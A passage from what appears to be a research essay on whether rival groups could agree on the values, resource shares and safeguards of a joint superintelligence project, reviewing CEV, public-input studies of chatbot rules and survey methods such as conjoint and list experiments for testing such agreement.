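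Leibo and colleagues think a society is held together by working methods for handling conflict, such as courts, elections, property rules and habits of compromise. These methods don't need everyone's approval. People may obey a law because they think the process that produced it was legitimate, because the police enforce it, because it serves their interests, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow the norms of the setting they work in and to change as those norms change. They also want communities to be able to adapt the systems, and the systems to answer to several centres of authority instead of one.

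They support this with evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. Like the studies in the previous section, this evidence doesn't show whether people would agree under ideal conditions, but their practical advice doesn't depend on that. If people won't converge within the lifetime of a joint project, its members need a way to live with disagreement, even if they would eventually agree.

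Leibo and colleagues' criticism of CEV is only partly fair. The AI is supposed to leave alone the questions on which people's extrapolated wishes conflict, so the proposal doesn't assume that everyone will converge. It does assume that extrapolated wishes deserve more authority than present ones, and they object to this too, because it treats people's actual disagreements as errors to filter out.

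In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix (2026) also treats this as a question for institutions. He starts from economists' work on what goes wrong when one person acts for another. An AI may have the wrong objective, people may be unable to check what it does, or it may favor some of the people it affects over others. Better engineering can't remove the last problem, because those people want different things. He therefore asks whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. He wants affected communities to be able to contest the answer.

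A patchwork works best when each community can have its own rules, and Gabriel doubts that advanced AI will allow this. He compares it to the internet, whose basic design shapes how people use it everywhere, despite governments' efforts to control it locally. Courts and elections work partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore them. A party that controlled an AI no one could resist would follow the rules only if it wanted to. The members of a joint project would therefore have to set up their institutions, and give them real control over the AI, before it became that powerful.

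### A procedure agreed before anyone knows the result

People who disagree about values could still accept CEV as a rule, just as the two scientists in the first section could both accept a method for finding an electron's mass. Arbital explains why they might settle on it. Alice can't easily ask Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support an AI that follows her extrapolated values, because they would agree only if they expected her values to be closer to theirs than Bob's are. According to Arbital, they would do better to include everyone, which is the obvious choice for people who need to agree on something.

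The two scientists may accept the method because each expects it to favor his own values. Suppose A and B are each 70% sure that humanity's extrapolated values will match their own, and each counts a match as 1 and a failure as 0. Both would prefer the procedure, worth 0.7 to them, to an equal split worth 0.5. But if their values are incompatible, humanity's extrapolated values can't match both. Like the bets discussed earlier, the agreement depends partly on overconfidence, and the loser may want to leave once the result is known.

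Arbital illustrates this temptation by imagining ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they choose CEV instead and check the result before the AI acts on it. They might be horrified to find no glorious deaths and overrule it. But if they don't check, they can't catch a technical mistake that would turn the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person inspect the result and say only yes or no, so that nobody could rewrite it based on what they saw.

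The people who build the AI may also fear the result for good reasons. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. It proposes a check that uses the extrapolated values of everyone who contributed to the project to accept or reject the result for all humanity. If the check rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's values that would lead them to act without concern for others if they had the power. If the check rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down.

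The contributors' veto protects them, but it weakens everyone else's reason to accept CEV, which was that the project treated outsiders as equals. A rival government would probably demand to become a contributor or build its own AI.

Even without the veto, people may disagree about who should count and how much. A commenter on Arbital's page imagined one person who wants equal weight for everyone alive, another who wants to include animals, a rich person who wants weight to match current influence, and others who want to include the dead or future generations. The commenter added that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it is natural to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to break away. That would favour researchers, investors and regulators, who have the most power to obstruct the project, so the weights that prevent conflict may not be the ones that seem fairest.

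### How much agreement is enough?

A rule that an AI should act on what people agree about must specify how many people have to agree. The earlier discussion of overlapping values showed that both a high threshold and a low one are risky. With a threshold of 80%, any group larger than 20% can block a decision, and any group of 80% or more can impose one. Raising the threshold to 95% protects more minorities, but it gives a veto to any group larger than 5% and still leaves smaller groups unprotected.

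Suppose a project has ten members, and each has an independent 90% chance of approving a good proposal. If the decision must be unanimous, the proposal passes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. With 100 members, it would pass about once in 38,000 attempts. If eight votes out of ten are enough, it passes about 93% of the time, but eight members can also vote to take the other two members' shares.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a group should weigh the time and effort of reaching agreement against the harm that a decision could do to those who oppose it, so how much agreement a decision requires should depend on the decision. A joint project could require near-unanimity for anything that is irreversible or takes away something a member already has, and let a small minority stop the AI while people investigate a danger. This resembles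 Yudkowsky's view that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about.

People would still disagree about which bar applies. Someone who thinks ageing is a disease would say an AI is letting people die if it waits for near-unanimity before curing it. Someone who thinks a natural lifespan is part of a good life would say the cure changes society for everyone and should have to meet the highest bar.

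The project also can't leave the choice of bar to the procedure itself, because the AI would already need a bar to combine people's extrapolated values. It could start with a provisional bar and let people's extrapolated selves revise it, but the starting point might decide the outcome. If the bar starts too low, a majority could lower it further and exclude everyone else. If it starts too high, people may never agree to change it.

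The members would therefore have to choose the first bar themselves, through ordinary negotiation. As long as each of them can still walk away, that first agreement has to be unanimous, so everyone must again prefer the deal to no deal. They could make agreement easier by guaranteeing each member certain protections, or a fixed share of the benefits, that no later vote could remove. Members would then have less to fear from being outvoted.

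### What the public wants from chatbots

Since 2023, researchers and companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans voted on short rules for a chatbot and proposed their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. A computer program sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and most statements had wide support in both. The groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights.

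The researchers favoured statements that both groups supported, using a score that roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 95% of one and 35% of the other support a statement. Its average support is 65%, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33. A statement that 60% of each group supports has lower average support but a higher score, 0.36. The score is one answer to the threshold problem, since a large group can't easily outvote a smaller one. However, it protects only minorities that the program identifies as a group, and one person in a hundred with very different values would barely affect it.

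Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules and compared it with one trained on rules the company had written. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This shows that a company can train a chatbot on rules the public chose, but not that the participants would have accepted the chatbot's answers on the questions that divided them.

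Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman looked for agreement on the values behind people's opinions in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including a request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about their values, meaning what they would pay attention to when giving advice. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows point towards the values that participants thought wiser.

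About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first. This is some of the best evidence that people will accept a procedure whose result they didn't choose. But participants lost nothing if the graph favored other values, and it is easier to agree on how to give good advice about abortion than on whether it should be legal.

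Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues focused more on differences between people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described their backgrounds and views and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose the subjects, including controversial ones, and rated the models' replies from 1 to 100. People from different backgrounds tended to raise different subjects, and the models' rankings depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. The ratings reflect taste as well as values, since someone may mark down a reply for being wordy.

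People may also seem to agree because researchers offer them too little choice. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared 21 language models with 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries. People's preferences varied much more than the models' replies did. A model's replies to the same question usually express similar values, so a traditional person and a secular one may pick the same reply because neither sees one they really like. The researchers instead had a model write replies that expressed different values, and used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons of replies.

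In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 people from around the world had ranked possible replies to questions on which people's values differ. Their rankings mostly agreed with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI changed the document in some places where they didn't. Some participants wanted the models to produce political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined to allow this because of the risk of mass targeting. Keeping the final decision for itself may have been wise in this case, but that arrangement wouldn't satisfy a rival government in a joint project.

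The Collective Intelligence Project has also run international surveys called Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people from more than 60 countries in a typical round. Participants answer set questions, write answers of their own and vote on one another's, so the organisers can look for answers that people in different regions support. Participants have repeatedly reported trusting AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But trusting a chatbot to help with homework doesn't mean consenting to be governed by one, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology.

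### From a chatbot's conduct to a superintelligence's goals

People may agree on how a chatbot should behave because its role is limited. Patients with different religions can agree that a doctor should be honest, keep their information private and explain the options, since each patient then decides what to do. A chatbot that gives balanced advice also leaves the decision to the user. A superintelligence that determines the world's future might leave much less for people to decide, so someone who wants a chatbot to be neutral about religion may not want a superintelligence to be neutral about it when shaping that future.

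Mistakes also matter less with a chatbot, because a user who dislikes one can choose another and the company can retrain it. People can therefore accept a rule they find only tolerable. They have reason to be much more demanding about a goal that nobody can change, especially if they think a small difference in values would mean losing most of what they care about. The questions in these studies also come from ordinary life, so the answers don't show whether people would agree about outcomes far outside it, such as what kinds of mind should fill a galaxy.

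Disagreement about chatbots probably carries over to superintelligence better than agreement does. If two groups can't agree on whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights, the same question would arise for a superintelligence, with more at stake. This inference can fail, because some disputes are about scarcity and might fade if everyone had plenty. Still, a project could use such studies to find out early which subjects it needs to bargain over.

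The studies provide more evidence about the rules for running a joint project than about its final goal. An AI that members can still correct or switch off is closer to a chatbot in that people can try a rule and change it later. People could have very different reasons for supporting rules such as honesty towards all members, safety tests before each new use, and a right to halt the system. They could adopt these rules while still disagreeing about what a superintelligence should ultimately do, provided that no member could use the interim system to settle that question alone.

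## How could compatibility be tested directly?

A direct test of compatibility would ask people whether they would accept a particular shared AI project, including everything it gives to other people, over what they expect to happen without one. In the notation used earlier, the test has to determine whether *uᵢ*(*x*) > *uᵢ*(*d*) for each person *i*, where *x* is the project and *d* is the no-deal outcome. Values surveys and trolley problems can't be used to determine this because they leave out *d*. Approval of a rule for a chatbot isn't enough either, because people can approve of it without giving anything up.

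The test described here is an illustration assembled from existing methods, most of which researchers developed for other questions.

### Whom to ask, and what to ask first

A direct test would need people from several countries and from the main political groups within each. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each. They set quotas for age, gender and education, but online panels reached few people with little schooling, so they had to weight some Indian respondents 17 times as heavily as the average one. About 39% of respondents failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully.

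Many people also don't answer surveys. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland reported a response rate of 7.9% for a survey of 1,202 Americans about AI. If people who distrust foreigners are less likely to respond, a test would overstate how many people would accept a deal.

Before offering any choices, the researchers should record what people value and, separately, what they believe about AI, because two Americans with the same values could give opposite answers to the same proposal if their beliefs differ. One who thinks China is ahead in AI, for example, will probably expect less from a race than one who thinks the United States is. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI, 36% named China, 12% named the United States, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

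Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, and those who saw more risk cared more about safety. But some people may call AI a risk because they think harm is likely, and others because they would mind the harm more. Researchers could test compatibility directly by asking people how likely a race is to end in catastrophe and how likely each side is to win it, and then how good or bad each result would be.

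### How a choice experiment works

The core of the test would be a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals that differ in several randomly assigned features. If people choose proposals with a feature more often than proposals without it, that feature is probably the reason, because randomisation balances everything else on average.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, a proposal for regulating AI could aim at people's safety or at technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals. The simplest summary of their answers is the marginal mean, the probability that people choose a proposal given that it has a certain feature:

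marginal mean = P(chosen | feature).

If a feature makes no difference, people choose proposals with it half the time (a marginal mean of 50%). Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

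These averages hide a disagreement between countries. People in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This matters because a joint project would be hardest to carry out without China and the United States, the two leading AI powers.

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that averages from conjoint experiments can point the opposite way from what most people want. Suppose 40 people out of 100 care most about having international rules and use safety only to break ties. The other 60 prefer national rules but care more about safety, so they consider the level of the rules only when both proposals match on safety. If everyone tosses a coin between identical proposals, the 40 choose international proposals 75% of the time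 and the 60 choose them 37.5% of the time. The marginal mean for international rules, which is the average rate at which people choose international proposals, is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 37.5% = 52.5%, even though 60% of people prefer national rules.

Another problem with using this method to test compatibility is that people who dislike both proposals still have to pick one. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. But Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than others did, probably because they use such scales differently, so ratings don't show which proposals people would refuse. The direct test would therefore add "no agreement" as a third option in every choice and describe what would happen without an agreement.

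A direct test should also let people say they aren't sure. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat this answer as having no opinion. Some of those people may instead have distrusted everyone on the list, and they would probably react to a joint project very differently from people with no opinion.

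### What people think of AI agreements so far

People can want their own country to lead in AI and still favor sharing control of it. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet among those who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked a multinational partnership or one between government and business.

An agreement's features also affect support for it. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of conference slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a 2024 conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. People preferred agreements that included more countries, and they generally wanted the United Nations to lead. When asked directly about their worries, they most often mentioned weapons and lost jobs, but proposals to protect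 personal data gained the most support. The researchers aren't sure why. Perhaps people think governments can protect data more effectively than they can restrain weapons.

Some support remains when pollsters mention a cost. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 American voters by the firm Change Research, in which a majority wanted stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and be enforced by an international agency. Afterwards, 74% supported the treaty (75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats), down from 81% in 2024.

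For *AI Governance*, the non-profit Fathom asked Americans to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI. It then reworded the principles to include drawbacks, such as verification "even if it slows innovation", and finally had people choose between principles that might conflict. A direct test of compatibility could introduce trade-offs in the same gradual way to see which of its participants' demands are firm.

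Researchers have asked less about what people want in the long run. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes a poll that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that machines did nearly all paid work, and concludes that they want the gains shared broadly and equally. Respondents may have been thinking only of other Americans, so a direct test would have to specify who gets a share. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, invited website visitors to choose between 12 possible futures with or without superintelligence. That format is close to what a direct test needs, but the visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent any population.

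### Choosing between AI futures

The direct test could vary these four features:

| Feature | Versions people might see |
|---|---|
| **Whose values the AI serves** | Each member's own, within its share of the resources; everyone's extrapolated values; nobody's yet, because the AI does only limited tasks |
| **How members divide resources** | Equally per person; equally per country; in proportion to present wealth |
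| **Safeguards** | Any member can halt the AI; a majority can halt it; outside inspectors can only report |
| **What happens without a deal** | A race with a 5%, 20% or 40% chance of catastrophe |

These make 81 combinations, but each person could judge nine and the researchers could pool the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign of interactions among their three features, but here a safeguard might matter much more with some divisions of resources than with others. For example, someone might accept equal shares only if their own side could halt the AI. The researchers should therefore use a first round to find promising proposals and then ask a new sample to judge each of those as a complete proposal.

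Changing the risk of catastrophe can reveal what kind of values people have. Suppose a race has a probability *c* of catastrophe and two sides are otherwise equally likely to win everything, so each wins with probability (1 − *c*)/2. Someone with linear values who doesn't care about the other side's share should accept a deal for 40% of the resources if *c* is above 0.2, because 0.4 is then greater than (1 − *c*)/2. Someone with satiable values might accept 40% even if the race were perfectly safe. Someone who refuses 40% when *c* is 0.9 probably dislikes what the other side would do with the rest, or doesn't trust it to keep the deal.

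The same choices would help distinguish conflicts of value from conflicts of belief. Two groups might be equally willing to accept a proposal when told the risk is 40%, but disagree in practice because one believes it is 40% and the other believes it is 5%. If one group refuses at every level of risk, the project needs a different proposal.

### The most popular proposal can fail

Suppose researchers ask three groups of equal size about three proposals in the second round. The fictional figures below are the percentages of each group who prefer each proposal to no deal. A group accepts a proposal if more than half of its members prefer it to no deal.

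| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Do all three accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares; any two groups control the AI** | 92% | 88% | 36% | 72% | No |
| **Equal shares; any one group can halt the AI** | 66% | 62% | 58% | 62% | Yes |
| **Group 1 runs the AI and pays the others** | 81% | 38% | 43% | 54% | No |

The first proposal has the highest average support, but Group 3 rejects it, perhaps because the other two groups could always outvote it. If people chose a proposal by average support alone, they would pick this one, and Group 3 might respond by building its own AI. The second proposal's average support is ten points lower, but it is the only one that all three groups accept.

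Whether a proposal passes depends on how much support each group must give it. If ratification required 60% in each group, the second proposal would fail in Group 3 by two points. Sample size also affects how certain the result is. With 1,000 people from Group 3, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a majority of the group almost certainly accepts the proposal. With 100 people, the margin is about 10 points, so true support could be below half.

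A group that accepts a proposal may contain a faction that doesn't. Group 1's 66% could be the average of two equally large parties, one with 95% in favour and the other with 37%, and the second party might leave the project after winning an election. But whatever the proposal, anyone who divides people in enough ways will eventually find a group that rejects it. The researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see the answers, starting with those that could block the project or build a rival.

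### Would people accept more if they knew more?

The researchers could randomly assign some participants to learn or discuss something before they choose, and compare them with participants who did neither. One group might read balanced evidence about the dangers of a race, though this may not change much. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an experiment in which Americans read different messages about an arms race with China. Most messages had little effect, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%.

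Other participants could deliberate with people from the other groups, since discussion among like-minded people can push groups further apart. The researchers could adapt the Global Dialogues for this, which Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, says already take place every two months.

A third set would learn what the other groups want, because people are often wrong about this. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published by Peter Andre and colleagues in 2024, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Correcting such mistakes can change behaviour. In a 2020 study in Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When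 the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose by about nine percentage points.

In both studies, people misjudged others in their own country. Beliefs about a rival country could be further from the truth or could be accurate. In the invented example, Group 3 might guess that only 20% of Group 1 would let any group halt the AI, and become more willing to join after learning that 66% would. But it would also learn that 81% of Group 1 would accept a plan to run the AI alone, which might make it more suspicious. The researchers should report such facts anyway, since a deal that depends on hiding them may not last.

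### Preferences people hide

Some people won't admit that they would reject a deal their government supports, or that they want a rival to suffer. A conjoint experiment helps a little, because respondents can reject a proposal without saying which feature they object to. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a study of Swiss public opinion, gives this as a reason to use the method.

A list experiment gives participants more privacy than a direct question. Half the participants see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I would oppose this agreement even if my government supported it". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody knows who they are. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett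 Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in list experiments. A test in China that relied on direct questions could therefore mislead researchers about support for any proposal the government had endorsed or condemned.

List experiments are too imprecise to estimate the size of very small groups. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, a test with 1,000 people in each half has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 77,000 people in each half. The method might reveal that a third of a country secretly opposes a deal, but it couldn't show whether 1% of people would want to create a hell for everyone else.

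### What the test would miss

Nobody in the test would actually gain or lose a share of the future. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* discusses why people may not do what they say in hypothetical situations, especially when the real decision carries a high personal risk. Conjoint experiments have sometimes predicted behaviour well. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared survey answers with real votes by Swiss towns on whether to give immigrants citizenship, and the best version of the experiment estimated the effects of applicants' characteristics to within about two percentage points on average. But Swiss voters knew what it meant to have a new neighbour, while people have no experience of being given a share of the future. If governments used the test to set the terms of a deal, people would also have a reason to bluff, for example by refusing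 40% in the hope of getting 50%.

People may have no settled opinion about a future they can't imagine. A respondent told that each country would get a billion galaxies may not know what she would want from one, and she might call the same minds blissful or empty depending on how the survey described them. The researchers could try several descriptions, much as the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested whether American voters' preferences about AI oversight stayed the same when the wording changed. If acceptance in Group 3 fell from 58% to 45% under different wording, the test would have shown only that the group had no settled opinion.

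The people who would negotiate a deal may want different things than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs prioritized safety over innovation less than others did, but few of these people run a government or an AI company. In a 2022 review of experiments comparing political elites with the public, Joshua Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. This is some reason to expect a test on the public to be informative about leaders, but leaders may also stand to lose office or a fortune if the project goes ahead. Researchers could put the same choices to officials and executives, though the sample would be small and participants would have strong reasons to hide what they would accept.

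People who aren't born yet can't answer, although an AI's permanent goal would affect them most. One partial remedy is to appoint someone to speak for them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues asked one member of some groups to represent later generations, and 60% of those groups chose the option that left more for later groups, compared with 28% of groups without such a member. However, the representative was a living person guessing what others would want. Researchers have also begun to test whether language models can stand in for human respondents in conjoint experiments, as in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026). A model trained on existing text has no better access than a living representative to the values of people who will grow up in a world that AI has changed.
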